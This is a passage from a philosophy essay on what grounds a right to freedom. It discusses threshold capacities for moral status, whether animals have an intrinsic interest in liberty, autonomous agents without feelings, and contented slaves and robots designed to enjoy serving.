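Arneson compares the threshold to a theory on which height determines moral status. In this theory, taller is better, and everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. We would want to know why the line is at six feet, and why someone seven feet tall doesn't rank higher. Arneson thinks Rawls leaves both questions open. Rawls never says where the minimum lies, and he merely stipulates that differences above it don't affect basic status.

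It might help to make the line thicker, so that everyone above 0.6 is clearly a person, everyone below 0.4 clearly isn't, and beings in between have an uncertain status. The two clear groups then differ by at least 0.2, which may well be a morally important amount. Arneson replies that this doesn't make the differences at the top unimportant. Tom and Priya are 0.35 apart. If a gap of 0.2 can separate beings who have a right to freedom from beings who don't, it is odd that a gap of 0.35 has no effect on how strong the right is.

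Another solution is to find a capacity that one either has or lacks. A Kantian might choose the capacity to set oneself a goal. Arneson imagines a being that sets itself a goal only three times in its life, once a decade, and the goal is always to have lunch. It has the capacity, but we would hardly call it a person. We value the ability to choose sensibly among complicated options at a reasonable speed, and that comes in degrees. Harry Frankfurt's second-order volitions are no better. Some deer might feel a passing revulsion against their desire to graze whenever they are in heat, and want that desire to stop moving them. They would then have second-order volitions that other deer lack, but this would be a silly reason to give them a higher status.

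Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, notes that one can still ask advocates of range properties why variation above the threshold is irrelevant. I think the case of the man who could manage his neighbour's life better than she does gives the capacity criterion a partial answer. If her right to freedom depended on how *well* she ran her life, his greater skill would count at least a little in favour of letting him take over, but it doesn't seem to count at all. She has the right because she has a life of her own to run, and Priya doesn't have a life of her own to any greater degree than Tom does.

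This answer doesn't tell us where to put the threshold. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, a 2025 article in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, accepts that some degree of a capacity will qualify a being while a slightly lower degree will not, and rejects the common reply that the line is merely vague. It proposes that crossing a threshold changes a being's status only moderately. This works well for some parts of freedom. Sam, at 0.49, could need help with large contracts and still have full protection against confinement. But it doesn't work well for ownership, because the difference between being for sale and not being for sale is radical. Protection from ownership would therefore have to start much lower on the scale than the power to sign contracts.

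### Refusing to look inside

Ian Carter (2011), in *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, gives a different reason for ignoring the differences. He argues that respecting people means treating them as opaque and paying attention only to their outward features as agents. An official who grades Tom, Ruth and Priya on their reasoning before deciding how much liberty each may have fails to respect them, even if her grades are accurate, because all three are competent agents and how well each reasons is none of her business. Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, adds that we can have moral reasons to attend only to the range property without denying that the differences exist.

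People often assess one another's abilities, and a hospital should do so before it hires a surgeon. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, answers this worry by separating two versions of his view. In the first, only the state and its citizens owe each other this kind of respect. In the second, individuals must also treat one another's *basic* capacities for agency as opaque, while the state must ignore some further capacities too. Under the second version, the hospital may test a surgeon's manual skill and knowledge, but not her general fitness to run her own life.

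It remains unclear why assessing people's abilities is disrespectful. If Tom's abilities affect his rights, ignoring them seems a strange way to honour him. Sagar (2017), in *Back to basics*, sets out Andrea Sangiovanni's explanation. People need a stable sense of themselves to live well, and others can damage it by infantilising or stigmatising them, so we should not look for grounds to rank them. Sagar objects that people differ in how vulnerable they are to such treatment, which brings back the original problem. He also doubts that a theory as intricate as Carter's could be the basis of the ordinary belief in equality. This second objection matters less, since people can have a good practice without knowing the best argument for it.

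### When competence needs proof

In practice, nobody assesses how autonomous Tom is, because the law presumes that adults are competent. The law makes no such presumption about an elephant or a robot, so someone has to examine its mind to find out whether it deserves a kind of respect that rules out such examinations.

This is awkward but not contradictory. An examiner can stop once she is satisfied that the being reaches the minimum, just as a driving licence doesn't show how well its holder did on the test. Asimov's judge does roughly this, since he never asks whether Andrew grasps the concept of freedom better or worse than the people who brought the case.

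Testing only non-humans is harder to justify. Some human adults would fail, but they never have to take the test, while an elephant who would pass remains property until somebody proves that she would. Carter's principle can't explain this difference, because it concerns how to treat beings who reach the minimum, not which beings to presume have reached it. A defender could say that the presumption reflects good evidence, since nearly all human adults would pass and testing them would insult many people to identify very few who fail. But if good studies showed that nearly all adult elephants would pass as well, a court should presume that the next elephant would too.

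The reason for not examining how much of the capacity someone has may be weaker in the elephant's case. She can't feel humiliated by a ranking she will never hear about. She could still have a complaint if people used the ranking to give her less freedom, but the wrong would then be the unequal treatment, not the examination.

### Waldron's several properties

Jeremy Waldron, in *One Another's Equals*, argues that no single characteristic is the basis of equality. According to Sagar, he relies on several range properties concerning personal autonomy, reason, moral thought and action, and love. His target is Hastings Rashdall, an early twentieth-century British philosopher and clergyman who wrote that defending the "higher" races might require sacrificing countless Chinese and black people. Rashdall drew a line among human beings like the one most people draw between humans and animals. We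 should be able to use a theory of equality to explain what was wrong with his view.

Using several properties makes it less likely that one weakness will settle how much a person counts. Tom may be a poor planner but a devoted father. Arneson points out that if several capacities matter, some individuals may have more of them than others, which creates a new hierarchy. People also differ as much in their capacity for love as in their capacity for reasoning. Waldron ultimately relies on his Anglican faith, and suggests that the same story of creation, sin and redemption applies to every human being. If that is true, it may well explain why our differences don't matter. Sagar objects that it gives unbelievers no reason to agree. It is also closer to the appeal to a shared human nature than to a capacity test.

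We still seem to need a property that makes people equals, even if we defend treating one another as equals simply as a good way to live together. Waldron (2024), in *Basic and Relational Equality*, maintains that ideals of this sort need basic equality as a foundation, and he seems right, because we would still have to know who "one another" includes. Rawls makes a similar point about a mere presumption in favour of equal treatment, adding that even slave and caste systems could satisfy it if their defenders offered grounds for the inequality.

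### Accepting a hierarchy

Shelly Kagan accepts the conclusion that the others try to avoid. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of his book *How to Count Animals, more or less*, he argues that the features that make a being matter morally come in degrees, and that unless there is some special explanation, we should expect beings with more of those features to count for more. He concludes that people count for more than animals, and some animals for more than others. It also seems to follow that some ordinary adults count for slightly more than others, which Kagan calls the problem of normal variation.

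It doesn't trouble him much, because the differences between people are tiny compared with the distance between a fly and a person. On a scale that included flies, Tom might score 0.96 and Priya 0.97, and we could ignore the gap in practice. But even a tiny difference can break a tie. If rescuers could free only one of two hostages and everything else were equal, the better planner would have the stronger claim on this view, though most of us would rather toss a coin.

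For people who want a firmer answer, Kagan suggests that status may rise in steps and stay flat within each one. It would be suspicious if the only flat step covered normal human beings, so he supposes there are others further down. *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (Brouwer and van der Deijl, 2020) reports that his book recommends perhaps four to six levels for practical use, because our knowledge and motivation are limited. A system of steps gives all ordinary adults the same status, but Arneson can ask why each line is drawn where it is.

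Kagan's main argument for hierarchy also has less force when applied to freedom. Brouwer and van der Deijl explain the argument this way: if animals count equally and are usually worse off than we are, then principles that favour the worse off would require us to spend almost all our efforts on animals. Kagan finds this too demanding, while Brouwer and van der Deijl think his argument can be resisted. Even if it succeeds, a right not to be owned or caged mostly requires people to leave others alone, so we could respect an elephant's right as fully as a woman's without devoting nearly everything we have to elephants. Kagan does not mean to defend caging animals either, since he calls our present treatment of them "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions".

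### Beings with more autonomy than we have

If status rises with ability, some beings could rank above us. Kagan finds this humbling but not unacceptable. Suppose visitors arrive whose plans span centuries and who would score 5 on the scale where Priya scores 0.95. Under the proportional rule, it would take 500 units of harm to justify locking up a visitor and still only 95 to justify locking up Priya. This doesn't permit the visitors to enslave us, and Brouwer and van der Deijl think Kagan convincingly rejects the objection that his view might. But the visitors could justify confining us much more easily than confining one another, and we would have to agree with their reasoning.

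A threshold of 0.5 would protect us better, because Tom and the visitors would all be above it and so have the same right. The visitors might then ask why the threshold isn't 2. We could hardly defend 0.5 by saying that it includes human beings, since the visitors could defend 2 by saying that it includes them.

A better reply is that being five times better at running a life gives the visitors no more right to take over Priya's life than the man had to take over his neighbour's. But if we rely on this reply, we can't put the threshold just below ourselves. An elephant may also have a life of her own to run, and making more elaborate plans than she does would not entitle us to run it for her.

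### How much formal status comes back

Once Tom is above the threshold, the law treats him according to his formal status, however able he is. Carter says that a person's status is, and ought to be, socially constructed so that it depends on the range property and not directly on the varying abilities that give rise to it. An elephant can never qualify under the rule that only a human being can be free, but she may qualify under a threshold of ability, since she may already be able to direct her own life.

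There is also a good case for letting beings stay in the category after their abilities decline. Suppose Tom has a stroke and drops to 0.49. If he then lost his right to freedom, officials would have to keep retesting anyone who might have slipped, and people near the line would never be secure. Carter's principle counts against such repeated inspections. Rawls thought that even if the capacity were necessary in theory, it would be unwise to withhold justice from people who lack it, because the risk to just institutions would be too great. If Tom kept his status, he might need help with his bank account, but nobody would have to reconsider whether he could be bought as property. Such a legal system would test a being's abilities only when deciding whether to admit it to the category, and only if it did not already presume the being to be free.

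## Feeling without autonomy, and autonomy without feeling

A court that tests a being before declaring it free has to decide what to test for. Typical adults can both feel and govern their own lives, so studying them doesn't show which ability gives them a right to freedom, and it might be either. Philosophers have tried to separate the two by considering beings with only one of them, such as a sheep, which can suffer but, as far as anyone knows, never reflects on its desires, or a machine that might one day reflect on its goals without feeling anything.

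### Why painless confinement might do no harm

Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, argues that freedom is good for most animals only as a means to other things:

1. A being has an interest in something only if it makes that being's life go better for it.
2. Freedom makes a life go better in itself only if the being is autonomous, meaning that it can frame, revise and pursue its own conception of a good life.
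3. Most sentient animals are not autonomous in this sense.
4. Therefore, freedom is good for most animals only when it brings them something else, such as relief from suffering.
5. Therefore, confining such an animal does not harm it if it loses nothing else.

On the interest theory of rights, these animals then have no right to freedom as such, though they may have strong rights not to suffer.

The second premise is the controversial one. Cochrane supports it with the film *The Truman Show*. Truman has good friends, a loving wife and a pleasant life, but he doesn't know that he is on television and that his friends and wife are actors. Most of us think that this is not a good life for him, and that he would be better off knowing the truth even if it made him less happy. Cochrane's explanation is that Truman could have planned his own life, but the producers planned it for him. This is persuasive,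 but it shows at most that being autonomous is sufficient to make freedom good in itself. The premise also requires autonomy to be necessary.

Cochrane compares a young gymnast with a show-jumping horse. If we bred and trained a girl to be a gymnast and allowed her no other life, we would plainly harm her, however kindly we did it. People do this to show-jumping horses, and the harm is much less obvious when they treat the horse well. He thinks this is because a horse cannot form a life plan. The horse does have preference autonomy in Regan's sense, but Cochrane replies that an animal can act on its desires without being free. A dog with a loving owner pursues food, comfort, exercise and company every day, whereas a slave with a kind master still cannot lead a life she has chosen.

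Others argue that freedom is good for animals because it lets them live as their species naturally does. Cochrane answers that this confuses being a good specimen with being well off. A stag who fights for territory behaves as stags naturally do, but the fight does him no good if he is seriously wounded.

His conclusion still restricts zoos. Polar bears and elephants need so much room that very close confinement always frustrates them, and Cochrane thinks an interest in freedom is no less important for being instrumental. He also makes an exception for great apes and for whales and dolphins. Anecdotes of gorillas expressing regret might mean that they can judge their own past actions, although some experiments suggest that even great apes cannot restrain their immediate desires. He says he doesn't know whether these animals are autonomous, and thinks states should ban keeping them in case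 they are.

The argument also applies to humans, including the severely disabled boy whom a gentle couple bought at birth. Cochrane accepts that people who lack autonomy have no intrinsic interest in freedom. He rules out enslaving them because it would harm them, and says nobody may ordinarily use them against the wishes of their parents or guardians. But the couple do the boy no harm, and they could be his legal guardians as well as his owners. Unless there is another objection to the sale, Cochrane's view seems to permit it. That is a good reason to doubt premise 2.

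### A comfortable zoo

In a hypothetical zoo, a tapir lives in several acres of woodland with a pool. She has company, good food and a vet. She is never frightened or bored, and she has never tried to get out. The zoo owns her and decides whether she mates, with whom, and whether she stays. On Cochrane's view, the zoo does not wrong her unless one of these decisions makes her life worse in some other way.

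Valéry Giroux (2016), in *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty*, holds that any being capable of agency has an interest in liberty, which a right to be free should protect. She rejects the positive conception of liberty as self-government and prefers either a negative conception, on which one is free if nobody interferes, or a republican one, on which one is free if nobody is in a position to interfere at will. The tapir is certainly an agent of some kind. *Animal Rights* distinguishes acting on judgements about what one has reason to do from acting on perceptions that feel good or bad. It attributes at least a minimal interest in liberty to beings capable only of the second, such as a tapir who finds the water inviting and wades in.

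The tapir is clearly unfree on a negative or republican conception of freedom, since the fence stops her and the zoo can do what it likes with her. It is harder to show that this is bad for her. John Hadley (2013), in *Liberty and valuing sentient life*, appeals to how people ordinarily value animals, especially to widespread concern about their pain. That seems a weak basis for an interest in liberty, because many people who are upset by an animal's pain are comfortable keeping a cat.

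In *The Intrinsic Value of Liberty for Non-Human Animals*, Wilcox (2021) gives a reason why agency itself might make freedom good. He imagines Florence, a horse whose ranger schedules every minute of her day and satisfies all her desires. She never decides when to eat, where to run or which horses to spend time with. She never even comes to want a swim in a particular lake, because the ranger always arranges her exercise before she can form the desire.

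Wilcox thinks that this harms her, and he argues from how we treat people such as James, who is severely autistic. James enjoys the game Jenga and likes doing as he is told, but he sometimes prefers to sit alone, though he gets less satisfaction from it. If his support worker tells him that he has to play, he will be more satisfied, but she will still have wronged him. We cannot explain this by saying that she disrupted his life plan, because he could not have made one. We already accept that adults who could make a life plan and never do still determine the course of their own lives, so it is odd to deny this of James, who lives in the same unplanned way. He is like a builder who has no architect but lays one brick after another and ends up with a house. If determining his life in this way is enough to make freedom good for him, it should be enough for Florence.

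This is a good argument against running an animal's life for her, but a weaker one against fencing her in. The tapir decides when to swim and whom to avoid, so she is much freer than Florence. Wilcox would say that the zoo still harms her to some extent, most clearly by choosing her mates. But he allows people to restrict an animal to prevent serious injury, which might justify the fence if jaguars live outside it. He also considers only negative liberty and does not address whether the zoo's power over the tapir is bad for her.

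Schmidt (2015), in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, argues that even if freedom is only a means to other goods, we cannot pursue those goods directly and ignore freedom. A woman who wants to teach would choose teaching whether she had ten careers open to her or could only teach or do nothing, but she is better off with the ten because she may change her mind. He calls this value of freedom "non-specific" because it does not reduce to the good that any particular option brings her.

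Animals' wants also change as they grow, and Schmidt adds that we know even less about what an animal wants than about what another person wants, because we can't ask it. A rule for many animals has to suit different temperaments. One cat may be happy never to go outside, but that does not justify locking all cats in. Schmidt describes Tommy, a dog he knew in Santiago de Chile, who could find out for himself what he enjoyed. Tommy took food from one family, visited others when he liked, and spent much of the day barking at cars.

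None of this condemns the comfortable zoo, because we stipulated that it meets all the tapir's needs. Real keepers have to find out what those needs are, and they can be wrong for years without noticing. Schmidt's argument therefore gives us good reason to doubt anyone who claims to run such a zoo, which probably matters more than judging an imaginary one.

In *Persons or Property*, Schmidt (2018) asks whether an animal could be free and still belong to somebody. The freedom he values for animals is a range of opportunities, which he had already said does not by definition require any particular legal status. He doubts that animals share humans' reasons for caring about status itself. The tapir doesn't know that she has an owner, so she can hardly resent it. Ownership may still threaten her opportunities, because a zoo that runs short of money could sell her to someone with a small concrete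 pen. A law could reduce that danger by regulating owners or by giving her rights that a guardian could enforce. On this approach, the case against owning her depends on which of these would work better, whereas we don't usually think the case against owning a human being depends on such a comparison.

### Whether animals care about choosing

Animals that can choose usually get more of what they like, so they may prefer choice only for its results. Experimenters have tried to remove this advantage by keeping the rewards equal with or without a choice.

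In *Preference for free choice over forced choice in pigeons* (1980), A. Charles Catania and Terje Sagvolden let pigeons peck for access to one of two situations. In one, the bird could get grain by pecking any of several keys, and in the other only one key worked. Grain came on the same schedule in both, but the pigeons tended to prefer having several keys. Catania suggested that this preference evolved because an animal with more than one source of food can still eat if one fails. If he is right, the pigeons may like having a spare key without caring about directing their own lives.

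Bonnie Perdue and colleagues came closer to isolating choice in *Do monkeys choose to choose?* (2014). Capuchin and rhesus monkeys completed a set of easy computer tasks for food. A monkey could select one icon to choose the order of the tasks, or another to let the computer choose. The number of tasks was the same either way. With enough practice, all the monkeys preferred choosing to having a random order. But a monkey that chooses also gets the order it likes best, so the experimenters next had the computer assign an order taken from the monkey's own earlier choices. Only some of the monkeys still preferred to choose, and less strongly. This suggests that the monkeys had chosen mostly, though perhaps not entirely, to get the order they liked.

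Other studies look at how control affects animals. Schmidt relies on a well-known and cruel experiment from 1967, in which Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to dogs in harnesses. Eight dogs could stop the shocks by pressing a panel, and another eight received the same shocks but could not stop them. The next day, each dog could escape further shocks by jumping a barrier. Six of the eight dogs that had lacked control failed to escape on at least nine of ten trials, while none of the others failed that often. The result is striking, but it concerns control over pain, and the tapir is not in pain.

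Susan Mineka, Megan Gunnar and Maribeth Champoux used rewards instead in a 1986 study of infant rhesus monkeys. Some infants could work devices that delivered food, water and treats. Others, rather like Florence, received the same things at the same times whatever they did. The infants with control later explored more and were less afraid of a mechanical toy.

The studies in zoos are less well controlled. In 2005, Megan Owen and colleagues compared the behaviour of two giant pandas when they were shut in their exhibit and when they could also go into rooms behind it. With the doors open, the pandas seemed less agitated and had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their urine. Stephen Ross reported in 2006 that a pair of polar bears paced less and played together more when they had access to an indoor den. Each study involved only two animals. Opening a door also gives an animal more space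 and privacy as well as a choice, so these results can't show which of the three helped.

Even a perfect experiment would not settle the dispute between Cochrane and Wilcox. If it showed that monkeys love choosing for its own sake, Cochrane could count this as one more desire that a good keeper should satisfy. If it showed that they don't care, Wilcox could still say that choosing is good for them. The experiments matter more for Schmidt, whose argument requires that control have benefits keepers could not easily provide otherwise. Mineka's findings on monkeys give it some support. None of the studies can show that an animal objects to being owned.

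### An agent that feels nothing

The philosopher Warren Quinn distinguished a morality of humanity, which requires us to care about the welfare of others, from a morality of respect, which protects the authority of rational agents to direct their own lives, even unwisely. Many philosophers think that most animals are protected only by the first of these. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that there could also be someone to whom we owe respect although she has no welfare. He calls her Artemis, says that she might be an alien or a robot, and gives her four characteristics:

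- She decides what to do by rational reflection and is not simply driven by impulses.
- Her judgements about what is good and what she ought to do are reasonably accurate and coherent, and she acts on them.
- She is competent at finding out about her situation, her options and their likely consequences.
- Her values do not come from manipulation that bypassed her control over her own mind.

Mogensen claims that these conditions are jointly sufficient for autonomy, but not that any of them is necessary. They are at least as demanding as the reflective autonomy that Gerald Dworkin described, and none of them refers to pleasure, pain or emotion. So Artemis could apparently meet them all without feeling anything.

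If so, Mogensen thinks nothing could be good or bad for Artemis. Most theories of welfare make it depend in some way on feelings such as enjoyment. He finds a reason for this in the popular idea that what is good for someone can't leave her cold, and everything would leave Artemis cold. He gives the example of Stan, a successful city lawyer who sincerely believes that life in a small town near his family would be best for him. But whenever Stan visits, he becomes glum, never smiles and can hardly get out of bed. Mogensen thinks Stan is wrong about his own good.

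Some philosophers will disagree, because they think knowledge or achievement is good for people whether or not they enjoy it. The idea is also a problem for Wilcox, who thinks choosing is good for Florence even if it doesn't affect how she feels. He would have to reject the idea, or say that the ranger fails to respect Florence but doesn't harm her. The second option fits quite well with his talk of animals' authority over their own choices. But then he would have to explain why we owe this sort of respect to an animal that cannot reflect, when philosophers usually reserve it for rational agents.

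Mogensen argues that we could wrong Artemis without harming her. He first considers a vegan whose housemate secretly adds meat to her lentil stew because she needs more protein. This is wrong whether she avoids meat for her health or for ethical reasons, so the duty to respect her choices cannot always depend on her own view of what is good for her. He sees no reason why the duty should disappear when the person choosing has no welfare.

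His other example comes from David Chalmers, who imagined Vulcans, conscious beings with goals and a rich intellectual life but no pleasure, pain, happiness or sorrow. Mogensen asks whether we could kill any number of them to give a hamster a huckleberry, and it seems obvious that we could not. Consciousness alone does not seem to explain this, since a creature whose entire mental life was one unchanging tone would hardly have much of a claim on us. Their value to others does not explain it either, because killing them would be wrong even if nobody else valued them. Their autonomy is the best remaining explanation. Capturing Artemis and selling her would interfere with her autonomy about as thoroughly as anything short of killing her.

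David DeGrazia and Joseph Millum object that only beings with interests have moral status. Many people would say, more simply, that nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing. If Artemis feels no distress when we lock her up and no relief when we let her out, they would ask why we should care which we do.

The answer depends on what it takes for something to matter to someone. Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. He doesn't enjoy it and sees no good in it. We can predict what he will do, but we can't make sense of it, and it is hard to see what he would lose if someone stopped him. Declan Smithies thinks the man lacks the right kind of feeling about radios, whereas Quinn thought he lacks any belief that turning them on is worthwhile. Mogensen thinks either the feeling or the belief would make his behaviour intelligible. If Mogensen is right, freedom can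 matter to Artemis because she judges that she has good reason to want it, perhaps to finish a proof or keep a promise. If Smithies is right, she is in much the same position as the man with the radios, despite her reasoning.

Mogensen seems to have the stronger argument. An exhausted juror may vote to acquit because the evidence is weak and feel nothing about it, but her vote still makes sense and we would wrong her by changing it. The example isn't decisive, since the juror has feelings at other times. But the objection succeeds against simpler agents. A program that works out how to reach a goal but has no view about whether the goal is worth reaching is too much like the man with the radios to have a claim to freedom on these grounds.

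Because Artemis has projects but no welfare, we would have to leave her alone but would not have much duty to help her. Mogensen points out that a man who needs money for food or medicine has some claim on us, but not if he wants it for his church, even if he cares more about the church. On Cochrane's view, by contrast, we must look after the tapir but need not let her go.

### Whether the agent must be conscious

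Artemis could still be conscious. She might see colours and be aware of her own thoughts without being pleased or troubled by any of it. It is much less clear that a being with no experiences at all could have a claim to freedom, and Mogensen does not try to settle that question.

Perhaps an unconscious being could be autonomous, but autonomy gives a being moral status only if it is also conscious. Mogensen worries that this resembles a prejudice, because we would protect one agent from interference and ignore the same interference with another. The comparison seems a little unfair. A person who discriminates by skin colour knows that there is someone who minds being treated that way, but we doubt that this is true of an unconscious agent.

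The other possibility is that no unconscious being could be autonomous. According to global workspace theories, information becomes conscious when the mind makes it available to many specialised systems at once. According to higher-order theories, a mental state becomes conscious when the mind represents that state. Artemis appears to need something like both mechanisms, since she has to bring all her reasons together and consider her own desires. But Mogensen notes that she might coordinate her mind without such a workspace, and that her thoughts about her desires might not be the sort of representation that produces consciousness.

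Mogensen is more attracted to an argument about evidence. When asked to guess, people with blindsight can often detect an object they have no experience of seeing, but they don't seem justified in believing it is there. If perception justifies our beliefs partly through what it is like to perceive, then an unconscious being could not have justified beliefs about its surroundings, and would not be rational enough to count as autonomous. He admits that parts of this are controversial. Even if the argument is sound, it seems to give the wrong reason. If consciousness matters to freedom, that is surely because there is then somebody whose life it is, not because her beliefs about her surroundings are better supported.

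Chalmers has also imagined zombies, which are physically identical to human beings but have no experiences. He thinks it is at least reasonable to believe that destroying any number of them would be permissible for a small benefit to someone conscious. Anyone who agrees about zombies but would protect Vulcans has to add consciousness to the capacity criterion as a separate condition, unless autonomy turns out to guarantee it. That would make the criterion much harder to apply. A court could find out how well Artemis reasons by questioning her, but not whether she is conscious, because an unconscious duplicate would give the same answers.

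## Beings that do not want freedom, or were shaped not to want it

Someone who is asked whether he wants to be free may be afraid to answer truthfully. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, describes in his *Narrative* (1845) how a rich planter, Colonel Lloyd, met one of his many slaves on the road. The man didn't recognise him, and when Lloyd asked whether his master treated him well, he said no. A few weeks later Lloyd sold him to a trader from Georgia. Douglass thought such punishments explained why slaves, when asked, almost always said that they were contented and that their masters were kind.

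Some slaves who said they didn't want freedom may have meant it. Suppose Samuel, a slave from birth, understands what freedom is, has met free men, and sincerely doesn't want to be free.

### The contented slave

If only those who want freedom had a right to it, Samuel would have no such right. His owner could take the right away by removing Samuel's desire for freedom, so indoctrinating his slaves would serve him better than chaining them. Asimov's robot Andrew, who treats the desire as necessary, would have to accept this result. The judge's ruling is safer, at least if we read it as a test of what a mind is able to want. Samuel is able to want freedom even though he doesn't want it now, just as a French speaker still has the ability to speak French while she is asleep.

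Making the desire for freedom sufficient for a right to it, instead of necessary, would not help much. Samuel might still have a right to freedom on some other ground, but a neighbour who longs to escape would have an additional claim, and the two men might differ only in how well their owners had trained them.

Owners tried to influence what slaves wanted. Douglass reports that they encouraged heavy drinking in the holiday between Christmas and New Year, and bet on which slave could drink the most whiskey without getting drunk. He believed they hoped to disgust slaves with freedom, so that the slaves would be glad to go back to work. He also wrote that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one." Thoughtlessness is a harder problem for the capacity criterion, because it threatens the capacity for autonomy as well as the desire for freedom. A defender of the criterion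 can answer that a slave kept ignorant could still learn what freedom is. That is true of nearly everyone who has been a slave, but it would not be true of a being designed without the ability to learn this.

### Why contentment is not consent

Jon Elster gave the best-known account of wants like Samuel's in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Someone has an adaptive preference when her wants have unintentionally adjusted to the few options she has. Elster distinguished this from learning and from deliberate self-discipline, as when a Stoic trains himself to want only what he can have. A woman who has learned that she prefers the city, having lived in both the city and the country, will probably go on preferring it wherever she has to live, whereas the fox would probably want the grapes again if he could reach them.

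This suggests a strange test for Samuel, since we would have to free him to find out whether he wants to be free. Even then, the test might not be conclusive. He might stay because he was old, or because his children were still slaves.

Adapting one's wants to one's circumstances can be reasonable. A runner who loses a leg may stop wanting to run marathons, and we would think him sensible. Elster's account describes how such wants arise, but it doesn't fully explain why Samuel's contentment should trouble us more than the runner's. One difference is that Samuel's owner could free him, whereas nobody can give the runner his leg back. It would be outrageous for the owner to cite Samuel's contentment as a reason not to free him, because his refusal to free Samuel produced it.

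Thomas Hill's essay "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973) identifies another difference, between choosing to please other people and deferring to them because one misunderstands or undervalues one's own moral rights. Hill objects only to the second. His examples are a black man who steps aside for white men and doesn't complain when less qualified ones take his job, and a wife who wears what her husband likes, invites the guests he wants, and thinks that serving him is her proper role. He argues that consent releases others from an obligation only if it is given autonomously, and that people who consent because they underrate their own moral status don't consent autonomously. So if Samuel says he doesn't mind being a slave because he thinks people like him were born to serve, he has not waived his right to freedom.

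Another man might understand his rights and still sell himself into slavery, perhaps to pay for his daughter's operation. Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should treat such a contract as void, even though he holds that an adult is sovereign over his own body and mind and that society may compel him only to prevent harm to others. We normally leave people's choices alone out of regard for their liberty. A man who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty, so Mill concludes that regard for liberty can't be a reason to hold him to the sale.

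Critics object that Mill is protecting the man from himself, which Mill's own principle forbids. But refusing to enforce the contract restricts him much less than forbidding the life it describes. He may work for his friend without pay until he dies, but if he decides to leave, the law will not force him back. Mill's conclusion is convincing, and it suggests that Samuel, once free, may go on serving his old master but nobody may make him do so.

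### Unfree under a kind master

Samuel's owner might say that he would never keep Samuel against his will, so freeing him would change nothing. An essay in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022) considers a similar case, ideally benevolent masters who do nothing to harm their servants, and uses "neo-republican" political theory to explain what is wrong with the relationship. Philip Pettit, the leading neo-republican, argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree under domination, which means that somebody has the power to interfere with them at will, whether or not he uses it. Samuel's owner has this power even though he is kind and Samuel doesn't resent it.

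In a 2011 article about Isaiah Berlin, Pettit argued that a power over someone makes them less free even if it is never used, rather than only putting their freedom at risk. Berlin had noticed that if being free meant not having one's wishes frustrated, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like his cell. That is absurd, so freedom requires the door to be open even if the prisoner would rather stay inside. Pettit then imagines that the prisoner flatters the warder into letting him out. If freedom required only open doors, the prisoner could free himself by flattery, which Pettit finds just as absurd. He concludes that freedom requires the door to be open whatever the warder wants.

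Berlin's point shows that Samuel's contentment doesn't make him free. Pettit's addition is more doubtful, because a prisoner who can now go for a walk does seem freer than before. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who think freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere, can say that the prisoner still isn't free both to go for a walk and to tell the warder what he thinks of him. Kramer also imagines a gentle giant who could subjugate everyone nearby but prefers to live alone and leave them in peace. On Pettit's view, the giant's neighbours seem unfree merely because he is there, which is hard to believe.

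An owner is more of a threat than the giant because the law backs him and he can pass his power on. When Douglass's master died, valuers ranked the slaves alongside horses, sheep and pigs so that the heirs could divide the property. Carter and Kramer can therefore explain why most slaves of kind masters were unfree. But even if every future owner were certain to be kind, Samuel would still do what he liked only because somebody let him. If he has a life of his own to run, he shouldn't need permission. Pettit's view explains this better than a theory about probabilities.

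### Servants designed to enjoy serving

Samuel's owner influenced the wants of an existing person, but an engineer might choose a being's wants before it exists. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends building robots that are persons and that want, by design, to do work we find unpleasant. His main example is a robot that loves doing laundry. He argues that this isn't slavery, because slaves work against their will. He also thinks that nobody can own a person, whatever they are made of, and that a robot that reasons its way out of its love of laundry must be free to leave. A family could pay for the robot's creation without owning it, as parents pay an obstetrician.

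In *Designing People to Serve* (2011), Petersen imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that makes people to order. Its buttons make people with ordinary human desires, people who dislike tobacco or love mathematics, and people who long to cure cancer, make others happy, or fold clean laundry. Petersen doubts that anyone can say where pressing the buttons becomes wrong. To the objection that designed people are not autonomous, he replies that natural selection could in principle produce someone with the same desires, and the machine could then make a molecular duplicate of her. It would be odd, he argues, if only the evolved person were autonomous.

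Petersen also questions whether designing the laundry lover wrongs her. She can't complain that she should have been a sculptor, because the sculptor would have been somebody else. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem. Petersen accepts that it may be wrong to create a worse life *instead of* a better one. But if we can make both people, the laundry lover is an extra person who is glad to be alive. He argues that if it were wrong to add worthwhile lives that fall short of the best, human beings would have to stop having children as soon as the machine could make people capable of higher pleasures.

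The nonidentity argument is not enough to support Petersen's defence. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, cites Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child solely in order to sell it into slavery. The child's life may be better than never existing, and the child could have had no other life, but the couple plainly act wrongly. Bales adds that a husband can wrong his wife by changing her restaurant order while she is out of the room, even if she ends up no worse off. So an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off, and Petersen's defence has to rest on his claim that the laundry lover is as autonomous as anyone else.

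Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, reject his defence. They describe Robo-Jeeves, a butler with human abilities who adopts his owner's political opinions and would gladly burn off his own legs to make the owner smile. He is his owner's equal but can't see it. His desires also depend on his owner's, but not the other way round, so if the owner changes his mind for no reason, Jeeves has to change his too. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that any AI with a moral status like ours should be able to appreciate its own value.

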